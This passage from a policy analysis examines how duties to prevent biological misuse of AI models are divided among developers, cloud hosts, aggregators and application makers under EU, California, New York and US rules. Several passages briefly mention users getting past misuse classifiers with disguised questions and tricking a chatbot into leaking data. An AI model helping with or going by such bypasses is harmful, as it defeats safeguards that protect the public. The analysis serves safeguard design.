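Suppose the Commission found that a biological classifier worked well on Anthropic's own service but badly on Bedrock. The powers Wilson Sonsini describes apply to providers, so the Commission would direct its order to Anthropic. Anthropic could then either ask AWS to install a better classifier or stop supplying Fable to Bedrock. The risk of a large fine gives Anthropic a strong reason to secure AWS's cooperation in advance. Influencing the cloud through the developer works best when the developer has enough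 bargaining power to impose conditions, and worst for open-weight models, whose developers may have no contract with the host.

The Commission's guidelines and FAQ treat cloud services as a route by which models reach the market, and set out no separate duty for a cloud to prevent misuse of another company's model. The Commission has looked more closely at clouds under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), a press release of 25 June, proposes designating AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers", although neither met the law's numerical thresholds. It describes them as important gateways between businesses and their customers. That position would also make them useful places to check for biological misuse, but designation would not require them to check for it.

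### California's and New York's definitions of a developer

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

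A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law counts expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, such as a passage from a microbiology textbook.

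Under SB 53, a company deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. AWS does this when it sells access to a frontier model on Bedrock. But deploying a model doesn't make AWS a frontier developer, because the law reserves that label for companies that train frontier models. The definition of deployment mainly determines when a developer must publish a transparency report about a new model.

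Google is a harder case because it sells Claude and also trains Gemini, which probably makes it a frontier developer. Most of SB 53's duties refer to the developer's own models. For example, Google's framework must cover "its" frontier models, and Google must report incidents that involve "its" models. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies when a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model". Read literally, that could require Google to publish a report before it offers a new version of Claude.

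This reading is probably wrong. A large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its own framework, which has to cover only its own models. It would make little sense to require Google to summarise an assessment of Claude that it had no duty to make. But the reading could still be argued from the wording, an issue that wouldn't arise for a cloud that trained no frontier models.

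A company that fine-tunes a frontier model usually falls outside SB 53 too. Fine-tuning counts toward the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the company itself must have used, or intend to use, more than that number. A customer that removed a model's biological refusals by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples would use far fewer.

SB 53 can still affect clouds indirectly. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to document how its models meet its safeguard standard in a partner's environment. If that requirement is part of the framework Anthropic publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could penalise Anthropic, but not AWS, under the law for a failure to meet it on Bedrock.

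These duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a developer used better training methods to match rival models' biological capabilities with less computation, the duties would not cover its model. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider how easily a company can tell whether the law applies to it, among other factors, but the department need not consider which company runs the model or can block its answers.

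According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier, amended version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, from 2030, of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The enacted law only requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. An auditor might have asked to see how the safeguards worked on Bedrock, but the bill would not have required AWS to give the auditor access.

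### Who must report an incident in California and New York

A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Biological misuse counts as an incident only if a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm, so a developer doesn't have to report that it caught and stopped someone asking for help with a weapon.

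If AWS's reviewers discovered that a Bedrock customer had used a frontier model to prepare a biological attack that killed people, SB 53 wouldn't oblige AWS to tell the developer or the state. The 15-day reporting period would start only when the developer discovered the incident. AWS could voluntarily report it to the state, because the Office of Emergency Services also accepts reports from the public. But SB 53's whistleblower protections restrict only how frontier developers treat their staff, so an AWS reviewer could rely on them only if AWS were itself a frontier developer. Other employment laws might help.

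New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host, license or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. Clouds, aggregators and makers of laboratory assistants are therefore not frontier developers unless they also train a frontier model.

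New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. A developer whose cloud provider never told it about an attack could therefore comply while the state remained unaware of the attack. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Under the Assembly's version of the amendments, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement identifying their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty clause could be read to include clouds such as AWS, which operates Fable on its servers, because it applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model without the required statement. The better reading is that the clause doesn't cover AWS, because only large frontier developers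 have to file. Even if a court disagreed, AWS would only have to file ownership information, which wouldn't improve any biological safeguard.

The Assembly text also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm. If a Bedrock customer caused an outbreak after AWS had delayed a classifier update, Anthropic could point to the delay. But victims can't sue under the Act, so any claim for damages against AWS or Anthropic would need another legal basis.

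Both state laws could face federal opposition. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. Trump's National Policy Framework for AI also calls for federal law to override state laws on AI development. If a court struck down these laws, or Congress overrode them, without a replacement, developers would lose their state duties and cloud providers would not gain any.

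### What US guidance asks of hosts

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives clouds a larger role. It is the second draft of voluntary guidelines from the institute, which is part of NIST, the US government's standards agency. Critics had complained that the first draft, from July 2024, covered only the companies that originally trained the models. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft is still mainly for those companies, but it adds advice for others in the supply chain and an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

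The institute's advice to a cloud provider depends on what the provider does. A company that supplies computing power should protect the model's weights from theft. A company that distributes models should adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, look for evidence of misuse and report it. An app store or similar platform should also apply its own safeguards to any model people can use directly through it.

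Bedrock fits parts of all three descriptions, because AWS supplies the computers, offers models from many developers and runs those models for customers. The advice to app stores would make the most difference to biological misuse, because it could mean running a classifier on every model, including open-weight models such as Qwen. But the institute names cloud companies as its example of a supplier of computing power, so AWS could reasonably conclude that it should follow the advice on protecting weights and that the advice on safeguards was meant for others.

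The institute advises application makers to start with what the developer tells them about a model's risks, then manage the risks of their own product. To follow this advice, the maker of an AI laboratory assistant would need to consider how users might misuse it, add safeguards before launch and monitor it afterwards. The advice is more specific than anything EU or state laws clearly require of the maker.

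The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends that developers monitor every channel through which they distribute a model, including cloud APIs, and ask the companies that run those channels to look for misuse and share information about their monitoring. It further recommends that developers publish how their safeguards apply in each channel, in as much detail as they can without helping attackers. If Anthropic and OpenAI followed this advice fully, customers would know which biological classifier ran on each cloud and how the developer and the cloud provider divided the monitoring.

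The developer can only ask a cloud to monitor, and the guidelines contain no penalty for a cloud that refuses. The institute also acknowledges that model developers may lack the expertise to judge chemical and biological risks. A cloud that sells models for all kinds of purposes is even less likely to have that expertise, so asking it to monitor for biological misuse may achieve little unless the developer also supplies the classifier and trains the reviewers.

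The public had until 15 March 2025 to comment on the second draft. The institute wrote the draft partly under a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft came out. The draft also relies on the National AI Initiative Act, so it kept part of its legal basis.

### Earlier proposals to make clouds check their customers

US lawmakers and officials have considered making computing companies check their customers, but mainly to find out who was training powerful models. One example is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. An earlier version, as summarised by the California Legislature, applied when a customer wanted enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator of the computing cluster would have had to assess whether the customer intended to use the cluster to deploy such a model. The attorney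 general could have sought a civil penalty from an operator that failed to do so.

That check would have missed almost everyone who might misuse a finished model. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer. An attacker might need only a few dozen such answers, but it would take roughly 500 billion to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model under SB 53.

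In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American companies that rent out cloud infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The reporting duty would not have applied to someone who asked an existing model about a pathogen.

The identity checks could have been more useful, because they might have made it harder for an unauthorised reseller abroad to open thousands of cloud accounts under false names. But like AI developers' own identity checks, they would have covered only the account holder. A rule designed for biological misuse would need to cover people who buy access to a model's answers and specify how far down the chain of intermediaries the checks should go.

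The table shows which companies each law or proposal obliges, or would have obliged. "No stated duty" means the text assigns no duty to a company that only hosts, resells or builds on another company's model.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who is obliged | Effect on clouds, aggregators and application makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | In force; the Commission can fine providers since 2 August 2026. The guidelines aren't binding | The provider, normally the developer | Clouds and aggregators: no stated duty. Application makers: duties for their own systems, and for the model itself if they bring one into the EU after its developer has excluded the EU |
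| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary | Developers that sign it | Developers recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees, modifiers and application makers, who take on no duty themselves |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | No stated duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same group as in California | No stated duty; the "any person" penalty clause is ambiguous |
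| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft of January 2025; voluntary | Nobody | Advises clouds to protect weights, model hosts to monitor for misuse, and application makers to manage their products' risks. Aggregators aren't named |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers and operators of computing clusters | Clouds would have checked customers who wanted enough computing power to train a covered model |
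| US customer-identification rule for cloud infrastructure | Proposed in January 2024 | American cloud infrastructure companies | Clouds would have verified foreign customers and reported certain training by them |

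## Arguments for placing the duty on the developer, the cloud or the intermediary

Current law puts most of the duty on developers, so anyone who wants a cloud provider or an application maker to do more has to justify shifting part of it to them. The usual argument, from the economics of accidents, is that the duty should go to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

### The least-cost avoider

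Economists call that party the least-cost avoider. American judges who use the idea usually cite the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose work on it includes *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), written with Jon Hirschoff. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of two barges about to collide. Only one has to turn, and a second turn would be wasted effort, so the law should require the barge that can turn at lower cost to do so.

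That reasoning works when precautions are substitutes, meaning that care by one party makes care by the other less useful. But several biological safeguards are complements. A classifier on Bedrock does nothing unless Anthropic writes it and AWS runs it, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two could prevent the harm at lower cost. The party with the lowest cost also differs from one safeguard to the next.

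| Safeguard | Who can provide it most cheaply | What that party needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer | Nobody later weakens the refusals |
| Real-time classifier | Developer writes it, inference operator runs it | Each needs the other |
| Cross-request monitoring | Whoever stores the traffic | Stable user codes, and biologists to judge hard cases |
| Account enforcement | Application maker or aggregator | A warning from whoever sees the text |
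| Vetted access | The researcher's institution, for identity and purpose; the developer, for the model's risks | An inference operator that applies the right settings |

Even for a single harm, people disagree about who the least-cost avoider is. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, imagine a model that gives someone false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the application maker could have added a warning, and the user could have checked the answer. For deliberate misuse, they suggest that the least-cost avoider may be the end user, who decides to cause the harm. But the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone planning an epidemic, so in biology the useful question is which company should stop them.

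Curl and Rozenshtein also argue that rules early in the supply chain, for chipmakers, computing clouds and data suppliers, suit harms that are easy to recognise without context, while rules for developers and application makers are better for harms that depend on how people use the model. Biology includes both kinds of harm, and the distinction also helps divide the work between a developer and the companies closer to the user. A request to turn a virus into a weapon is dangerous whoever sends it, so the developer's classifier can block it everywhere. A detailed virology question could help either a vaccine project or a weapons project, and a company closer to the user is better placed to find out which.

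Lawsuits are a poor way to enforce safeguard duties. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that when the parties can't tell which of them could prevent an accident at the lowest cost, each has a reason to rely on the other's care, and both do too little. They favour fines for failing to take a precaution, because a company has to pay whether or not an accident follows. Their result applies mainly to strangers who have no time to negotiate. Anthropic and AWS can agree on who does what, but the problem is more serious for open-weight models, because their developers may never speak to the companies hosting them.

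Ramakrishnan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about frontier AI for a different reason. He argues that because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models, liability after the fact is inadequate by itself, and in some respects perverse. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating the risks properly.

### Should the developer's rules follow the model?

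The first argument for placing the duty on the developer is that it tests the model before release, so it is the first to learn what the model can do in biology. It also writes the misuse classifier and can retrain it when someone finds a way past it. If safeguards differed between clouds, an attacker would choose the cloud with the weakest, so the developer's rules should apply wherever the model is sold.

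Anthropic comes close to this position. It applies its rules for Covered Models on every platform. It also designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let customers hold their own records, to work the same way through a cloud as through its own service. In early 2024, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, made a broader version of the argument in *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*. It complained that developers put filters on their own chatbots but required almost nothing of companies that used the same models through an API. It wanted developers to enforce their usage policies on those companies and require content moderation. The report was about misuse in general, and developers have since done much more, as the classifiers on Bedrock show.

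The main difficulty is that the developer may not see the traffic. Many customers bought access through a cloud to keep their traffic from the developer. The security research firm Securosis made this point about the June data-sharing rule, writing that "Bedrock's neutrality was the product."

A developer can set the rules for a cloud without seeing the data. AWS now stores and reviews Fable traffic itself because Anthropic requires it to. A developer could therefore be held responsible for making sure that every cloud runs each safeguard, and could refuse to supply any cloud that won't. This works for Fable, which no one can sell without Anthropic's permission, but not for an open-weight model, because its developer can't withhold weights it has already released.

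### The cloud as police officer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for placing duties on cloud providers. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, and only a few companies run them. Those companies already measure each customer's usage for billing, and they can cut a customer off immediately. Governments already give banks and airlines similar duties to check their customers, keep records and refuse service.

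Heim and colleagues propose four roles for a cloud:

- **Securer:** protecting the model's weights and other sensitive data from theft.
- **Record keeper:** keeping track of who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident later.
- **Verifier:** checking who customers are, and whether they are doing what they reported.
- **Enforcer:** restricting or ending access for customers who break the rules.

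They intend these roles to add to developers' duties, not replace them. They write mainly about clouds that rent computing power to AI companies, and they exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, as Bedrock does with Claude. But they say the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate such services.

The roles carry over to Bedrock quite well, and verification may be easier there. Heim and colleagues found that a cloud renting out computers could easily suspend an account but could not check the details of a customer's work without looking at the customer's code or data. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model itself, so its software can check conversations, and for Fable its staff may read flagged ones. The enforcer's role is particularly useful for open-weight models. One of the paper's examples is a cloud refusing to deploy a non-compliant model, and a cloud could likewise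 refuse to host any open-weight model above a certain level of biological capability without a suitable classifier in front of it.

A cloud may have no one who can tell a worrying virology question from a routine one, and it has often promised customers not to look at what they send. The lack of expertise is easier to fix, because a developer can supply a classifier and train reviewers. The promises were the cloud's own commercial choice, and AWS has already made an exception for Fable. A cloud could make more exceptions for dangerous models, provided it told customers before they chose the service.

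Conflicts of interest are harder to fix. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud and a developer with close financial ties, such as Amazon and Anthropic, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny and whistleblower protections. Curl and Rozenshtein add that strict rules for American clouds could push customers to less regulated ones abroad. This problem is serious for open-weight models, which anyone can host, but much smaller for Fable, because Anthropic chooses which clouds may sell it.

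### What the customer knows

The best argument for placing the duty on the customer is that it knows who is asking and why. A manager at a biotechnology company already knows whether a scientist's question belongs to an approved project, while an outside company would need weeks to find out. The scientist's employer can also discipline or dismiss her.

The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (2024) argues that a stockbroker using a general AI model can prevent violations more cheaply than the model's developer, because the stockbroker has a compliance team and knows the industry's rules. A large pharmaceutical company with its own biosafety committee is in a similar position, but a software start-up with three employees or a customer who wants to use the model to make a weapon is not.

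*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that shifting risk management to end users can undermine it when they lack practical control. A company that makes a laboratory assistant with Claude can't retrain the model or install a new classifier on Bedrock, so making it responsible for those measures would shift the blame to it without improving the safeguards. It can, however, check its users, assign each one a code and act on warnings. It would be reasonable to limit intermediaries' duties to tasks like these, with stricter identity checks for applications aimed at biologists. These duties wouldn't stop a customer that is itself malicious, so safeguards against a customer shouldn't depend on that customer's cooperation.

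### One accountable party per activity

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project of the standards body OASIS, tried to settle who is accountable for what in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework divides an AI system into five layers, and its main rule is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps." The accountable party answers for the result, while other companies may do or support the work. CoSAI calls the developer the "model provider".

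| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party | A biological example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, compliance and training | Organisation using the AI | Deciding which staff may use Fable |
| Information | Data, access and content filtering | That organisation, or the developer | Filtering answers about pathogens |
| Application | Software built on the model | Application maker, or the supplier of its agent software | A laboratory assistant's own filter |
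| Platform | Running and fine-tuning the model | Cloud, or the developer | Running the classifier |
| Model provider | Training and supplying the model | Developer | Refusal training |

CoSAI's own worked examples concern ordinary business risks rather than biological misuse. In one, an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data. The developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such tricks, the cloud for keeping customers' systems separate, the application maker for the missing guardrails, and the organisation for deciding what data the chatbot could reach, so each has something specific to fix. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), which introduced the framework, describes the usual alternative, in which the developer blames the configuration, the cloud blames its customer, and the application team blames the model.

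CoSAI's framework builds on the shared responsibility model that cloud companies have used for years. According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), the cloud provider secures the hardware and the software that divides it between customers, while customers secure their own data, accounts and applications. The provider takes on more of the security when it manages more of the system. CoSAI adds separate layers for the customer's industry rules and for training the AI model, and it names other parties besides the provider and the customer.

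The older model also assumes that customers have a reason to do their part, which fails in biology. A company that leaves its customer records unprotected usually suffers for it. An epidemic would mostly harm people who had never used the AI model, and the customer might be the person trying to cause it. CoSAI leaves penalties for failing to meet a responsibility to laws and contracts.

Its rule is also less clear-cut in practice. CoSAI lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers, as the table shows. The rule applies to activities rather than whole layers, so this doesn't strictly break it, but someone still has to divide the activities between the two parties. CoSAI also marks the customer's part of three layers as "Shared" for services like Bedrock, which it gives as an example.

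CoSAI makes the developer accountable for the model's safety systems and gives the cloud only a supporting role, but on Bedrock, Anthropic's staff cannot enter the servers that run the classifier. Elsewhere, CoSAI expects the company that serves a model, which here would be AWS, to monitor the model's outputs for safety. Security practitioner Robert Chuvala's unofficial guide to applying the framework to Claude, *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, advises dividing activities more finely until each has one owner. This could reconcile the two expectations by making Anthropic accountable for writing the classifier and AWS for installing it on time.

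### The case for overlapping duties

Holding only one party accountable is a weak arrangement when one mistake could cause a catastrophe. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no company in the chain fully understands how the system works, so each may miss something that another would catch.

An invented example shows how much a second safeguard might be worth. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that someone makes a serious attempt to get weapons help through a particular application, and that success would cause $100 billion of damage. If the model's classifier misses one attempt in ten, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Suppose the application maker adds a filter that misses four attempts in ten. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, 4 per cent of attempts get past both, and the expected loss falls to $4 million a year. The filter is therefore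 worth up to $6 million a year, even though it misses four times as many attempts as the classifier. If the harm were a $1 million fraud instead, the same filter would be worth up to $60 a year.

This is the main reason to treat biology differently from most misuse. The least-cost avoider principle is a reason not to duplicate protections, but when the potential damage is large enough, even a mediocre second protection can be worth adding. The example depends on the two filters making different mistakes. If the application maker installed another copy of the developer's classifier, the same disguised question would probably get past both.

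Two filters also block more harmless work than one. If each wrongly blocks 5 per cent of legitimate biology questions, and their mistakes are again unrelated, together they block nearly 10 per cent. A second check based on something other than the text, such as the user's identity or history, would add protection without refusing as many ordinary questions.

Liability law already has a form of overlapping duty. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that product liability makes every company in the chain of sale liable to an injured person, and the court leaves the companies to settle who finally pays. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest something similar for AI harms that are wrong in any context, such as child sexual abuse material. Help with an obvious request for a biological weapon would fit that description, but help with ordinary virology would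 not.

There is also a good theoretical argument against putting the duty only on the companies closest to the user, such as the makers of laboratory assistants. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that shares revenue with a specialist company adapting its AI model. In this setup, weak rules for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, while appropriate standards for both companies make it safer than no regulation or rules for only one. Fast Company Middle East compares this to food inspection, where suppliers may become careless if only restaurants have to check their ingredients. The result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing companies, and developers have other reasons to keep their biological safeguards strong.

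Overlapping duties can still be clear. The Center for American Progress rejects any system that holds just one party accountable, while CoSAI wants one accountable party for each activity. An arrangement satisfies both if two companies run different checks and each answers for its own. CoSAI's complaint about finger-pointing applies when two companies are supposed to run the same check and each assumes the other is doing it.

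### An alert about a colleague

Suppose a biotechnology company with 60 employees buys Fable from Anthropic under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The monitoring software detects that one virologist's questions over three weeks could add up to a plan for making a virus more dangerous, and it alerts the company's security staff.

The security staff can read the virologist's questions, but Anthropic's employees normally can't. The company can question her, check her project and suspend her. Anthropic could suspend the whole company, but may not learn enough to consider doing so. Anthropic's usage policy binds both the company and the virologist, but neither its main terms nor the state incident laws require the company to report the alert.

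The argument for leaving the duty with the customer is that the company can quickly find out whether the project is genuine. CoSAI also makes the organisation accountable for monitoring its employees' everyday use of AI tools. The argument for placing the duty on the developer is that nobody outside the company knows about the alert. On Bedrock, AWS runs the monitoring and could provide an outside check, although the customer still reviews the alerts.

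The company should investigate first, but it shouldn't be able to ignore a serious alert. It could have five working days to record why it closed the case, after which Anthropic would learn the alert's category and severity but not the text. Recording the reason would take an honest company a few minutes, and if a dishonest company invented one, investigators could check the record later.

### Thirty thousand users under one name

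Suppose an aggregator has 30,000 customers and sends all their requests to a developer under one identity. One customer asks a series of questions about spreading a pathogen through the air, and the questions arrive mixed in with everyone else's requests.

The developer can see the questions but can't tell that they came from one person. The aggregator knows which account sent each one, but may not have kept the text. The aggregator can also close a single account, whereas the developer can only block individual answers or cut off all 30,000 customers. The developer's terms bind the aggregator, but the main AI laws don't appear to require the aggregator to prevent misuse.

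Under all three positions, the aggregator should attach a stable code to each customer's requests, since no one else can. The positions differ on who should ensure this. If the duty falls on the developer, Anthropic or OpenAI should refuse requests without codes. If it falls on the cloud running the model, the cloud could make codes a condition of service, much as Heim and colleagues want clouds to verify their own large customers. Those who put the duty on the intermediary would make the aggregator directly answerable to a regulator.

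CoSAI's framework doesn't fit aggregators well because it makes the end user or the organisation using the AI accountable for identity and access. That is reasonable for a bank with thousands of staff, but an aggregator's customer may be one person with $5 of credit, who would then be accountable for checking their own identity.

The developer's rule is probably the best of these because it would apply to every aggregator at once. A threat to refuse only the requests without codes would be more believable than a threat to cut off the whole aggregator. Cutting it off would lose the developer the revenue from 30,000 customers, and the loss would be greater with a larger aggregator. For open-weight models, the host or the law would have to impose the duty.

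### A classifier three days late

The last case is also hypothetical. A developer discovers on Monday that people can get past its biological classifier by disguising their questions. It installs an improved one on its own service on Tuesday, but a cloud that runs the same model does not install it until Friday.

During those three days, the developer knows about the weakness but can't see who is exploiting it on the cloud. The cloud has the traffic but may not know what to look for. Customers probably know nothing about it. Only the cloud can install the new classifier, and it can also suspend the model. Whether the developer can demand either step depends on a contract that the public can't read. The developer may also be bound by its own safety framework and by EU law, while the cloud is bound mainly by that contract.

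Those who place the duty on the developer would hold it responsible for the delay, because it chose the cloud and could have insisted on a deadline. CoSAI's framework supports this view, since it gives the cloud only a supporting role in the model's safety systems. Those who place the duty on the cloud would reply that it is unfair to punish the developer for a server it can't access, and that doing so may not make the cloud act any faster. The customer, an application maker, has almost no part in this dispute because it can't install the classifier and may not know that one is needed.

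The cloud provider should be responsible for installing the classifier by a deadline, and the developer for delivering it promptly with a description of the attack. Until the classifier is installed, either company should be able to suspend the model, or send all biology questions to a weaker one, without the other's agreement. One company will sometimes use this power unnecessarily. The suspension of Fable in June shut out every customer for more than two weeks over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor. Sending only the biology questions to a weaker model would be much less disruptive and would still protect against the new attack.
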